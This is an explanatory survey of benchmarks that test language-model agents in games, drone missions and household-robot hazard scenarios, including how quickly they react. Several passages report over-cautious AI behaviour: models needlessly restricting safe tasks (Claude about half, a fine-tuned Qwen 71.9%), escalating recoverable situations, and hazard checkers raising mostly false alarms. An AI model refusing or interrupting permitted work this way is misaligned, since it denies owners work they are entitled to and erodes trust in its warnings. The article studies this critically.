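Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested models on 118 arcade-style games in *GVGAI-LLM*. A short program in a special language defines each game's objects, what happens when they touch, and how the player wins or loses, so researchers can make a new game by writing new rules. Software translates the rules into English and draws the current scene as a grid of characters. The model receives both at every step and replies with one action.

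A small board in this style, made up for illustration, might look like this:

```
bbbbbbb
b.a.b%b
b...b.b
b.....b
bbbbbbb
```

Here b is a wall, a is the player's figure, % is a diamond and a full stop is open floor. Rows and columns count from zero at the top left, so the figure is at row 1, column 2, and the diamond is at row 1, column 5. Only two characters separate them in the text, but a model that heads straight for the diamond moves right once and is then blocked by a wall. The shortest route takes seven moves: two down, three right and two up. A model that mistakenly treats row 3 as above row 1 will press "up" first and hit the top wall.

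Li and colleagues saw both kinds of error. Models confused up with down, treated distant objects as adjacent, and walked repeatedly into a wall that separated them from a key. The standard prompt makes such repetition more likely because it contains no record of earlier moves, so after a failed move the model gets almost the same prompt as before.

Other errors involved the rules. In some games, the player's symbol changes when the player picks up a key. The prompt explains this, but Gemini sometimes treated the new symbol as an unrelated object and concluded that the player had disappeared. Models also failed to recognise that they could push a box, or stood still when they needed to act. The benchmark doesn't require models to discover rules, so these errors are failures to apply stated ones.

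### Useful steps and wins

The researchers measure the share of meaningful steps, which are those that change the game or the reward. Waiting, pushing against a wall again and undoing a recent move don't count. If a model on the board above moved right once and then pushed against the wall nine times, about one step in ten would be meaningful. They also measure

step efficiency = 1 − (average steps in won games / maximum steps allowed).

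With a limit of 100 steps, winning in seven would score 0.93.

GPT-4o-mini played one round of each of 540 levels and failed 477 of them. About half of its steps were meaningful, so it was often active without getting closer to a win. The efficiency figures are hard to trust, because GPT-4o-mini scored 0.98 in the game Defem without a single win, although the formula can't produce a number without wins. The software may have counted an early death as a quick finish.

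Li and colleagues then compared several models on six of the games. The table gives win rates for some of these models, a reinforcement-learning policy, and OLETS, a search program that tries out moves in a simulation before choosing one.

| Player | Aliens | Boulderdash | Escape | Realsokoban | Sokoban | Zelda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 80% | 0% | 44% | 0% | 52% | 72% |
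| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 0% | 36% | 4% | 28% | 8% |
| Search program (OLETS) | 100% | 56% | 68% | 0% | 24% | 76% |
| Reinforcement-learning policy | 64% | 0% | 12% | 0% | 12% | 8% |

The large gap between GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, suggests that weak planning caused many of the failures. o3-mini even beat the search program in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Misreading the map may have caused fewer failures, since adding exact coordinates to the prompt helped GPT-4o-mini win only two more games out of 25 at Aliens and one more out of 25 at Escape.

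The prompts may partly explain the poor results. A published example shows a board with diamonds and enemies as separate objects, but includes strategy advice to avoid "enemies (gems)". A model that followed this advice would avoid the diamonds it may need to collect. All the models in the comparison are also old by late-2026 standards.

### A puzzle with a hidden rule

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) withheld part of the rules and made the world unreliable. The player has to collect three keys and leave through a door, but the board contains only two keys. The third has to come from one of two "rule tiles" or from a tile whose contents are hidden until the player uses energy to reveal them.

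A rule tile changes depending on the player's energy. If energy is high, the tile becomes a key half of the time. If energy is low and a hazard is next to the tile, it becomes a hazard. Otherwise it becomes empty floor. The prompt lists these possible outcomes but doesn't mention energy as the cause.

Several disturbances operate at once:

| Disturbance | How the game applies it |
|---|---|
| Limited view | The player sees only five by five squares around itself |
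| Noisy view | Each square has up to a 20% chance of appearing wrongly |
| Failed moves | Up to 10% of moves fail, and more when energy is low |
| Changing conditions | Every 25 steps, the "weather" can change how reliable actions are and how much energy they use |
| Sudden relocation | Every 50 steps, the player jumps to a fixed square |
| Changes in the player | At step 100, moves become less reliable and sensing costs more |
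| Spreading hazards | A hazard can spread to a neighbouring square at each step |

Five models played 50 games on each of three sizes of board.

| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Excluding Qwen3, the models won 45% of games on the smallest board, 33% on the middle one and 32% on the largest. Limited sight can't explain the low score on the smallest board. Its outer squares are all walls, so the playing area is four by four, and a player on any of the four central squares can see all of it.

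Bad luck probably explains some of the losses. If both rule tiles are used at high energy, and a tile that fails becomes empty, the chance of getting at least one key is

1 − 0.5² = 75%.

The hidden tiles can provide more keys, but some boards have few or none of them, so even a perfect player would lose some games. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka compare the models only with each other, which leaves unclear how far they fell short of perfect play. Each game has just two rule tiles, too few for a player to learn by experiment how energy affects them, so the puzzle tests how a model acts without knowing a rule more than whether it can discover one.

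The four stronger models tended to spend energy in the opening steps on widening their view or revealing hidden tiles, and after that they mostly moved. GPT-5 mini did this most, and its wins took the fewest steps on every size of board. But it won only 43 of its 150 games, while each of the other three won between 57 and 61, so its low step count may partly reflect winning only the shorter games. Qwen3 instead tried to interact with tiles from the start and used up most of its energy early. It was also the only model that ran without extended reasoning, so its strategy may not be the only reason it failed.

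The later disturbances had little effect on the wins. Wins took between 23 and 85 steps on average, except for Qwen3's single win at step 110, so most came before the change in the player at step 100. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a model would notice that the machine it controls had begun to respond differently, as a drone does when a rotor is damaged.

Some of the disturbances that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested one at a time appeared to help. GPT-5.2 won almost every game when it was moved to the fixed square every ten steps, perhaps because the jumps helped it explore. But each setting had only five games, so a single game changes the win rate by 20 percentage points.

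### Drone missions from camera images

A drone's camera doesn't supply a clean map or a list of objects. In *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents*, Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues (2026) built MissionBench, a set of 120 simulated missions in five environments, including a city, a forest and a savannah. The missions include reading a number plate, inspecting a burning ship, dropping a package beside a tent and following a road. The 22 models tested were not fine-tuned for flight, beyond any such training their developers had included.

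At each step, the model receives up to three recent camera images and a list of its past actions. It picks a direction and a distance or angle, and software carries out the move on the drone. The main results come from 30 missions in three of the environments, with three attempts at each mission.

Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded most often, in 34.8% of attempts, followed by Gemini Robotics 1.6 with 32.2% and Gemma-4-31B with 26.7%. Most of the others were below 10%, including Claude Opus 4.6 with 3.3% and GPT-5.4 with 2.0%. People flying with a keyboard succeeded in 84.4% of attempts. When they had to use the same images and commands as the models, they still succeeded in 70%, so the awkward controls explain only a small part of the gap between people and models.

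Larger models usually did better. Within the Qwen 3.5 family, success rose from 0% for the model with 2 billion weights to 10% for the one with 27 billion. But Qwen 3.6 27B scored only 5.6% at the same size, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better than the larger Opus 4.6.

Planning many steps ahead wasn't the main obstacle in most missions. The target was usually at least partly visible at the start, and the largest permitted move covered a quarter of the distance to the finishing position. A drone could therefore cover the distance in about four moves, plus turns and corrections, and it had 20 steps available. Patrols were longer and allowed 50 steps.

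### Why the missions failed

The models failed in different ways. Navaratnarajah and colleagues sorted the failures of two of them with simple rules.

| Failure | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted or went back and forth until time ran out | 36.6% | 6.7% |
| Reached the area but didn't complete the task | 15.9% | 28.9% |
| Ended at the wrong height, place or angle | 8.5% | 24.4% |
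| Stopped too early | 7.3% | 14.4% |
| Collided at least three times | 7.3% | 8.9% |

The shares for each model add up to well under 100%, so the breakdown leaves some attempts unexplained. It still shows that GPT-5.4 mostly had trouble reaching the target, while Gemini 3 Flash more often got there and then made a mistake, such as reporting the wrong animal.

To test perception separately, the researchers showed each model single images from ten other missions and asked it to draw a box around the target and estimate its distance. Box accuracy correlated with mission progress at 0.46, so it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in progress between models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the best distance estimates but still failed nearly every mission. Seeing the target in one image is evidently much easier than keeping track of it while the drone moves.

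Some of the criteria are also strict. An inspection counts as successful only if the drone finishes within 5 m and 15° of the position a human pilot chose. People using the same controls as the models passed only 46% of inspections, so in some of the inspections the models failed, the drone may have had a reasonable view from another angle.

Collisions didn't end a mission. Gemini 3.1 Pro collided in 4.3% of its steps and typically used about nine of its 20 steps per mission. If collisions were independent, about a third of missions that long would include at least one. Collisions probably cluster, which would lower that share, but even a much lower share would be unacceptable for a real drone. Gemini Robotics 1.6 succeeded almost as often and collided in only 0.1% of steps, so a model can complete missions with few collisions. But a low collision rate alone is weak evidence of good control.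 A drone that moved at random also collided in 0.1% of its steps, because it mostly flew through open air.

The missions contain unfamiliar places but no moving obstacles or sensor noise, and the models had to find targets more than avoid dangers.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize (2026), a foundation that runs reasoning contests, launched a much purer test of rule discovery in March 2026. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a collection of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions or stated goal. Players have to try the controls, work out what they do and what counts as winning, and apply what they learn to harder levels. People could solve all the games, while leading models scored 0.26%.

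Two months later, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their runs to explain the low scores. The models often identified what a control did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus identified within six actions that one control rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined them to copy the target pattern.

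The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a puzzle about combining keys as Breakout, a game about hitting bricks with a ball, and wasted its actions on that idea. Relying on general knowledge from text carries this risk, since a new hazard that resembles a familiar one can trigger the wrong response.

A lucky success could be just as misleading. Opus cleared the first level of another game in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered from its mistake. A car might likewise get past one obstacle for the wrong reason and then repeat the manoeuvre where it is dangerous.

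By the end of 2026, newer models had beaten these scores, partly because they were allowed to keep their earlier reasoning. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the paint game when its reasoning was kept from one move to the next and condensed when it grew too long. No leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up.

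ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard set-up, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with its reasoning preserved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results announced on December 4.

| Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
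| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Preserving the model's reasoning mattered more than how much it reasoned per move. At its "low" effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% under the standard set-up and 98.0% with its reasoning preserved. Some apparent failures to discover rules therefore occurred because the model lost what it had already discovered. A record of the current game is also safer to rely on than a memory bank of past cases, because it describes the rules the model still faces.

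GPT-6 Astra turned its discoveries into compact notes on where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In a separate set-up where it could also run code, it wrote programs for a maze with guards. The programs first found a route, then handled combat, then predicted the patrols, and the model checked those predictions against what happened. A controller would need to do much the same with an unfamiliar opponent.

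The games are new to the model, but its training may have partly prepared it for them. ARC Prize keeps the games used for these scores private, but it publishes others in the same format, and developers could train on those. The games also use only basic ideas such as objects and movement, so they combine familiar elements in new ways, which theory suggests a frozen model can handle.

### What a machine can't try twice

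A player can discover rules by experiment only if it can survive its mistakes. In a puzzle game, pressing the wrong control usually just wastes an action. A car that has to find out how well its brakes work on ice must test them gently, before a pedestrian steps out. GPT-6 Astra's low action count is encouraging, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure whether those actions would have been safe. The games also wait while the model chooses an action, and their rules are deterministic, so one observation can settle a question that would take many trials with a slipping tyre or a gusting wind.

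Seeing and steering may now be harder for the best models than working out rules. GPT-6 Astra nearly cleared ARC-AGI-3, yet it needed two attempts to drive a real car slowly round a course of cones. MissionBench also supports this, since the models it tested mostly failed even though they knew their controls and their task. But its main results come from models older than GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has yet tested the two difficulties together by giving a current model a camera, a moving machine and a rule to discover.

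## Does recognising a hazard lead to a safe response?

A model that sees a scene clearly and knows its controls must still turn what it sees into a safe action. Suppose someone tells a household robot to water a plant on a windowsill with a power strip directly below. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses this scene to show that danger often comes from the action, since the strip is harmless until the robot pours water above it.

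The model controlling the robot must do four things. It must notice the power strip and explain that water could run off the sill into the sockets. It must then choose the right type of response, which here is to take a precaution and then water the plant, because refusing would leave the plant dry when it could be watered safely. Finally, it must give an action that works, such as moving the strip away before picking up the watering can.

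A model can identify something correctly and still respond wrongly. In the robot defence game, models sometimes described a drone as civilian and sent a robot after it anyway. *AGENTSAFE* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous instructions for simulated household robots, therefore scores perception, planning and execution separately. Completing a dangerous instruction counts as a failure, so a robot that is good at finding objects does more harm if its planner doesn't refuse. But refusal is the wrong response for the plant. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses one test for rejecting unsafe commands and another for writing plans that are both safe and feasible.

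### Same room, different instruction

Researchers can test whether a model has connected a hazard with an action by keeping the picture the same and changing only the instruction. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,512 pairs of instructions built this way. Both instructions in a pair sound ordinary and the room looks safe, but following one would probably cause an accident. In one scene, the robot can safely light a candle on the coffee table, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill would bring the flame close to the curtains. In the plant example, the pair might be to water the plant above the power strip or to water another across the room. A model passes only if it approves the safe instruction and rejects the unsafe one.

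The 13 models in the main comparison had an average pass rate of 24.1%. They approved 88.1% of the safe instructions but rejected only 30.1% of the unsafe ones. In 70% of pairs, they gave the same verdict both times, usually approval.

Tossing a coin for each instruction would pass 25% of pairs, but comparing the models with this baseline understates their ability. The models gave different verdicts on the two instructions in 30% of pairs, and about four-fifths of those pairs had the verdicts the right way round, compared with the half expected from coin tosses. The models could distinguish the dangerous action to some extent, but their verdicts seldom reflected this.

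Most of the errors seem to begin with a failure to recognise the hazard. GPT-5.2 reviewed the explanations that all 16 tested models gave for their wrong answers. In 78% of the missed hazards, the explanation never mentioned the detail that made the action dangerous. In only about 5% did a model describe a danger and approve the action anyway. The explanations are an imperfect record, though, because a model may have detected the dangerous detail and left it out as irrelevant.

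The 24.1% also depends on the scenes, which an image generator produced. On 50 pairs based on real photographs, the same 13 models averaged about 48%. That is still poor, but the gap suggests that the generated set is harder than many real rooms. The models are also old by late-2026 standards. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B did best, passing 38.6% of the generated pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 28.7% and GPT-5.2 passed 15.7%.

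Models can learn this skill. After fine-tuning on 2,418 of the benchmark's examples, a model with seven billion weights passed 90.8% of the remaining pairs, up from 27.7%. Those pairs came from the same generator as its training examples, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle other kinds of hazard.

### Six types of response

Approving and rejecting are both wrong responses to the plant above the power strip. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses six types of response instead. The plant examples in the table are made up for illustration.

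| Response | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The task is safe as it stands | Nothing electrical is near the plant |
| Refuse | The goal itself is harmful | Someone asks the robot to pour water into the strip |
| Clarify | Essential information is missing | There are two plants, and only one should get water |
| Constrain | The task is fine with precautions | The strip has to move first |
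| Recover | Something went wrong, but the robot can fix it safely | The can tipped over and wet only the sill |
| Escalate | Only a person can make the situation safe | Water has reached the strip |

The benchmark has 1,092 single-image tasks, which use the first four responses, and 540 tasks with a sequence of two to eight frames, which use all six. There are three checks, and an answer must pass each one before it reaches the next. First, the model must choose the right type of response. Second, it must identify the risk or the missing information, although tasks that are safe to continue skip this check. Third, its next action must be suitable. To pass this last check, a request for clarification must also contain a useful question, and a list of precautions must cover at least half of those in the reference answer.

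The scoring considers the type of response first, so a model that spots the strip, explains the danger correctly and then refuses gets no credit for spotting it. Readers therefore can't tell from the scores how many wrong choices began with a missed hazard.

| Model | Test | Right type | Right type and risk | Fully correct | Safe tasks restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Single images | 72.6% | 69.6% | 56.1% | 49.2% |
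| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sequences | 72.4% | 67.0% | 61.5% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Single images | 70.6% | 67.7% | 55.8% | 41.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sequences | 72.6% | 65.6% | 57.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Single images | 53.4% | 41.8% | 24.1% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Sequences | 54.6% | 40.4% | 26.9% | 22.8% |

Of the 16 models that Cui and colleagues tested without fine-tuning, Claude Opus 5.5 most often gave fully correct answers, though it led GPT-6 Astra by only three or four tasks on single images. When they chose the right type of response, both models usually identified the risk too, and Claude did so more than nine times out of ten. Most of Claude's failures came from choosing the wrong type of response, and on single images many others came from proposing the wrong action.

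Claude also restricted about half of the single-image tasks that were safe to continue and 42.1% of the safe sequences. "Restricted" means any response other than proceeding, so a needless question counts the same as a refusal. Ambiguous tasks don't explain the rate, because three experts who labelled a sample without seeing the reference answers accepted a second type of response for only about one in twenty of the safe tasks. Claude went ahead in fewer than 5% of the tasks that required refusing, asking a question, taking precautions or bringing in a person. Some of that safety probably comes from general caution, as it did for the driving models that slowed down everywhere.

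### Right about the danger, wrong about the remedy

In 162 of the sequences, the right response was to continue with added precautions. GPT-6 Astra chose that response in 114 of them and also identified the risk in 107 of those, but its handling was adequate in only 78 of the 107. In the other 29 (27.1%), it failed only at this last step. The next action was wrong in 14 of these, the precautions covered too little in six, and both problems occurred in nine. In the plant example, such a failure might be an instruction to pour slowly while the strip is still underneath.

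The older GPT-5.5 did better here. It failed at the last step in 15 of 119 cases, and its answers were fully correct in 64% of these sequences, compared with 48% for GPT-6 Astra and 51% for Claude. Newer models are evidently not always better at finding a workable precaution.

Models can recognise unsafe actions and still write unsafe plans, even when perception plays no part. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev et al., 2026) gave nine models written descriptions of homes that listed every object and its condition. In one test, a model judged whether a single action was safe. In the other, it wrote a complete plan for a chore such as boiling a potato, in a home with about 12 potential hazards, and a simulator checked every step. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of the unsafe actions, but with the basic prompt only 35.8% of its plans finished the chore without a safety violation.

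Some of that drop is to be expected, because a plan has many chances to go wrong. If a model avoided each of 12 hazards independently, as often as it recognised unsafe actions, the share of plans without a violation would be

0.992¹² ≈ 91% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 0.918¹² ≈ 36% for Qwen3-32B.

The actual shares, including plans that didn't finish the chore, were 37% and 28%. Accumulated small errors could therefore explain most of Qwen's result but very little of Gemini's. Gemini could recognise nearly all the hazards when asked about them, but its plans for chores such as boiling a potato often failed to address them.

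The prompt accounts for part of this. The judging test included a safety reminder, whereas the basic planning prompt only showed example plans from hazard-free homes. When Farag and colleagues added examples with hazards, written safety guidelines and a chance to revise the plan, the share of Gemini's plans that were both safe and successful rose to 78.2%. But the guidelines summarised the hazards in the benchmark, so those hazards were no longer unseen. The 35.8% is therefore the better guide to how the model handles hazards that nobody has mentioned.

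Some of the violations are minor, such as leaving a cupboard open. With the fullest prompt, 62% of Gemini's unsafe runs failed because it left the home in an unsafe state, for instance with a fridge open or an appliance running. Across all nine models, 57% of the hazards they encountered with that prompt received no remedy.

### Recovering alone or calling a person

When something has already gone wrong, the model has to decide whether the robot can fix it. The robot can wipe a wet windowsill, but a person has to deal with water inside a live power strip. *EmbodiSafety* has 99 sequences in which the robot can fix the problem and 53 that need a person.

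The models make opposite errors. Claude Opus 5.5 handed 22.2% of the recoverable situations to a person, but it tried to recover alone in only three of the 53 cases that needed a person. Qwen3.5-35B almost never called a person too early, but it tried to recover alone in 45 of those 53 cases. Trying to recover alone when a person is needed is usually worse for whoever is in the room. Calling a person too early is still a problem, particularly if nobody is nearby or the machine can't wait.

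Training can make a model less likely to attempt recovery when a person is needed, but more likely to hand over prematurely. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on about 40,000 examples. Before training, the model attempted recovery in 52.8% of the cases that needed a person, and afterwards it never did. But its premature handovers rose from 7.1% to 55.6% of recoverable cases, and the trained model restricted 71.9% of the safe sequences.

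The make-up of the training data probably explains much of this caution. "Proceed" was the right answer in only 220 (about 2%) of the 10,073 training examples with sequences. The share was 27% among the single-image examples, and the trained model restricted only 17.4% of the safe tasks on single images.

The right choice between recovering and calling for help also depends on what happened earlier. One picture of a puddle beside a power strip doesn't show whether the puddle is spreading or the robot has nearly finished mopping it up. When Cui and colleagues removed the past frames, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of fully correct answers fell from 57.4% to 43.1%. Shuffling the frames instead lowered it to 44.4%, so their order mattered almost as much as having them. The four weaker models lost at most about three points without the past frames, because they had made little use of them. The experiment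 didn't include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

### A separate hazard checker

If a model overlooks hazards while planning a chore, a second model could check for them. EMBGuard, the checker Choi and colleagues built, receives a picture of the scene and the planner's proposed action. It reports whether the action is risky and, if so, names the type of risk and describes the hazard. In the plant example, it should report an electrical risk from the strip below the sill, and the planner can then change its plan.

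The planner can stay frozen in this arrangement, but the checker has had further training. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned two small versions of Qwen3-VL on 15,100 pairs of generated images and actions. A hazard missing from those examples may be as new to the checker as to the planner.

Choi and colleagues' checkers are competitive with much larger commercial models, as they report, but none of the models did well. On 329 real photographs, the larger checker judged 54.3% of cases correctly, compared with 47.3% before fine-tuning and 58.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Risky and harmless cases are roughly balanced, so guessing would score about 50%. People scored 85.6% on a sample of the same test. The larger checker reached 71.2% on generated images like those in its training set.

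Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were mostly false alarms. It called 83.3% of the harmless cases risky. When it checked each step of simulated household tasks, it caught 88% of the dangerous steps, but only 22% of its warnings were right, so most of the stops would be unnecessary if a planner stopped at every warning.

This seems to contradict *GuardianBench*, where the models approved too much and Gemini 3 Pro, a later model from the same family, wrongly rejected only 7.5% of the safe instructions. The scenes may explain part of the difference. Lu and colleagues removed every scene from GuardianBench that looked dangerous before anyone acted. Many of the harmless cases in the EMBGuard test, however, show a real hazard that the proposed action avoids, such as a robot moving the power strip instead of watering the plant. A model that judged mainly by how dangerous a room looks would therefore approve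 too much on GuardianBench and too little on the EMBGuard test. Prompt wording probably matters too, because other harmless cases in the EMBGuard test contain no hazard at all. Nobody has run the same models on both tests with the same prompt.

Correct warnings seem to help planners. Choi and colleagues passed reports from several checkers to three planning models and compared the planners' next actions with remedies written by people. When a report named both the type of risk and the hazard correctly, the planners chose a matching remedy 90.4% of the time. The rate fell to 78.5% when only the type of risk was wrong, 58.6% when only the hazard was wrong, and 28.4% when both were wrong. This drop may overstate the value of a good explanation, because scenes that are easy to explain may also be easy to fix. Still, it makes sense that a planner warned about a slippery floor would mop it and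 leave a hazardous power strip in place.

### From one answer to a running machine

*EmbodiSafety* and *GuardianBench* test single decisions, mostly on generated images, against answers that the researchers set. Generated images are used partly because hazards such as electrical fires are dangerous to stage, but they may contain oddities that a photograph would not. Some harmful requests in *EmbodiSafety* are also obvious from their wording, so the image is not always needed. GPT-5.6 Sol got 32.3% of the single-image tasks fully right from the instruction alone, compared with 50.3% when it could also see the image.

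The reference answers look fairly reliable. The majority view of three independent experts matched the reference type in 94.0% of sampled single-image tasks and 91.7% of sampled sequences, well above the roughly 72% that the best models achieved. GPT-5 graded the explanations and actions, and it passed about one in twenty answers that human experts had failed. Using two other models as graders instead changed the scores of five tested models by at most 1.5 points. However, GPT-6 Astra helped to review the reference answers and was later tested against them.

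A robot that acts repeatedly can correct some of the errors these tests count, such as picking up the wrong cable, but it can't undo spilling water into a live socket. Most safety filters would not prevent the spill, because they limit distances and speeds, and a watering can held at a safe distance from every obstacle can still drip on a power strip. Unless an engineer has written a rule about water and electricity, the language model's judgement may be the only protection.

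Needless caution also adds up over a job. If a robot made five independent decisions that were all safe to continue, and restricted each with the 42.1% probability measured for Claude on sequences, it would get through all five without an unnecessary interruption only

0.579⁵ ≈ 6.5%

of the time. Its owner might soon start to ignore its warnings, including the correct ones.

A perfect score would still leave a lot untested. An answer can pass the check on precautions while omitting half of them. Cui and colleagues also rejected frames in which a key object was hidden or blurred, so the models were never tested on, for example, a power strip half covered by a curtain. All these tests also accept a description of the action in words. A robot could decide to move the strip for the right reason and still knock the watering can off the sill while reaching down.

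## Can the model react in time, or fall back safely?

A correct decision doesn't help if it arrives too late. Language models write their answers one token at a time, so the delay is roughly

thinking time = number of tokens × time per token.

At 20 ms per token, a 200-token answer takes 4 seconds, and a car at 15 m/s travels 60 m in that time. If the car then brakes at 6.5 m/s², it needs another 17 m to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead, a car that brakes at once will stop in time, but a car that waits for the model needs the answer within about 0.85 seconds, which is enough for only 42 tokens.

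Models that reason before answering usually write far more than that. Opus 5 typically needed four to five seconds in the AutoAgent0 tests, and a real car at 15 m/s would have covered 60 to 75 m in that time.

Engineers can shorten the model's reasoning, run a fast model alongside a slow one, do the slow reasoning in advance, or slow the machine while the model computes its response.

### Games that don't wait

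*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced Real-Time Reasoning Gym, three games that continue while the model thinks. In Freeway the player crosses lanes of moving cars, in Snake it collects food that soon disappears, and in Overcooked it prepares meals with a partner. The game advances one step each time the model generates a set number of tokens, so the results don't depend on hardware speed. If the model has no action ready, the game carries out a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

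The researchers compared a quick responder, a slow planner and AgileThinker, a system that runs both. The quick responder, DeepSeek-V3, chose an action at every step without extended reasoning. The planner, DeepSeek-R1, could reason for several steps before returning a sequence of actions. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are averaged over the three games. The researchers allowed 8,000 tokens per step when comparing easy and hard games, and used games of medium difficulty when comparing time limits.

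| System | Easy games | Hard games | 32,000 tokens per step | 4,000 tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick responder | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Slow planner | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| AgileThinker | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

The quick responder always answered in time, but it failed to account for consequences a few moves ahead. In one game of Snake, it steered toward the nearest food, and the snake trapped itself three steps later. The planner predicted the trap, but the snake kept moving while the planner reasoned. The snake then followed a plan made for an earlier position and hit a wall.

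AgileThinker avoids both errors by running two threads at once. The planning thread starts from a snapshot of the game and reasons without interruption. Towards the end of each step, the reactive thread reads the latest state and whatever the planning thread has written so far, then picks an action. It can act before the plan is finished and ignore any part that no longer fits. With 8,000-token steps, AgileThinker worked best when the reactive thread had about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games. With only 500, the reactive thread had too little time to use the plan.

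These steps are very long for a moving machine. DeepSeek's service generated about 21 tokens a second, so 8,000 tokens took over six minutes, and even the tightest limit allowed about three minutes. When Wen and colleagues repeated the test in real time with six-minute steps, AgileThinker scored 0.88 in Freeway, compared with 0.24 for the quick responder and 0.12 for the planner.

AgileThinker's advantage over the quick responder may disappear at shorter reaction times. In hard games with the newer DeepSeek-V3.2, AgileThinker averaged 0.55 with 8,000 tokens per step and 0.39 with 4,000, while the quick responder averaged 0.42 with both. A car that must respond within a second has far less time than it takes to generate 4,000 tokens.

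Conventional software can also perform about as well as a language model when a hazard moves predictably. In another version, DeepSeek-R1 wrote programs to play the games. On the hardest level of Freeway, its programs scored 0.53, compared with 0.51 for AgileThinker, because a simple search works well when the speed of every car is known. The programs did much worse than AgileThinker in Snake and Overcooked.

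### Current models against a running clock

Newer models still do much worse when the clock keeps running while they think. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 50 timed tasks on simulated websites and in games, and the best success rate was 44%. Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks when the clock stopped while it was thinking and 14% when the clock kept running. Slow servers were only part of the problem, because Claude still completed only 30% when the clock advanced one simulated second for every 64 tokens, regardless of server speed.

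The games are the closer comparison for a moving machine. People succeeded in 72% of their attempts, and the best model in 31.7%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the models every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds.

A controller needs both speed and good judgement. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six games in which the last command stays active until the next one arrives. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds to respond, while Jev, a model that selects from a list of options, took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six games when they paused for each response. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Most of the models tested responded in under a second, but no model averaged more than 16.62.

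Faster chips would solve only part of the problem. *Exstill* (2026) describes a chip design that would generate tokens 43 times as fast as a graphics processor and cut a turn of reasoning to 57 ms. A car at 15 m/s travels less than a metre in that time. But the design is for conversation and finance. A vehicle would also need time to process its sensor data and change course.

A slow model can also help by thinking in advance. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, try out corrections in paused copies of the games, and write instructions for Jev to use later. After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19 without any change to its weights. The trials were essential, since instructions based only on records of the failures left the average at 13.08. But the trials used the same six games as the final test, with different levels or starting conditions,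 so the experiment doesn't show that a model with fixed weights can cope with a hazard nobody has rehearsed.

### Training under time pressure

Another approach is to train the model to decide how long to think. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B by trial and error on versions of Frogger, another road-crossing game, and Snake. The games kept running while the model reasoned, and the software inserted each new observation into its reasoning as it arrived. The researchers gradually tightened the time limit, starting at 1,600 tokens per step.

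The lowest limit tested was 50 tokens per step, which takes one second at 20 ms per token. That is much closer to what a vehicle needs than AgileThinker's steps of several minutes. At this limit, on versions of Snake used in training, a model trained in games that waited for it scored 0.02, and the new training raised the score to 0.85. On a version left out of training, in which the snake had to eat numbered food in order, the score rose from 0.01 to 0.60. Training in games that did not wait for the model accounted for most of both gains.

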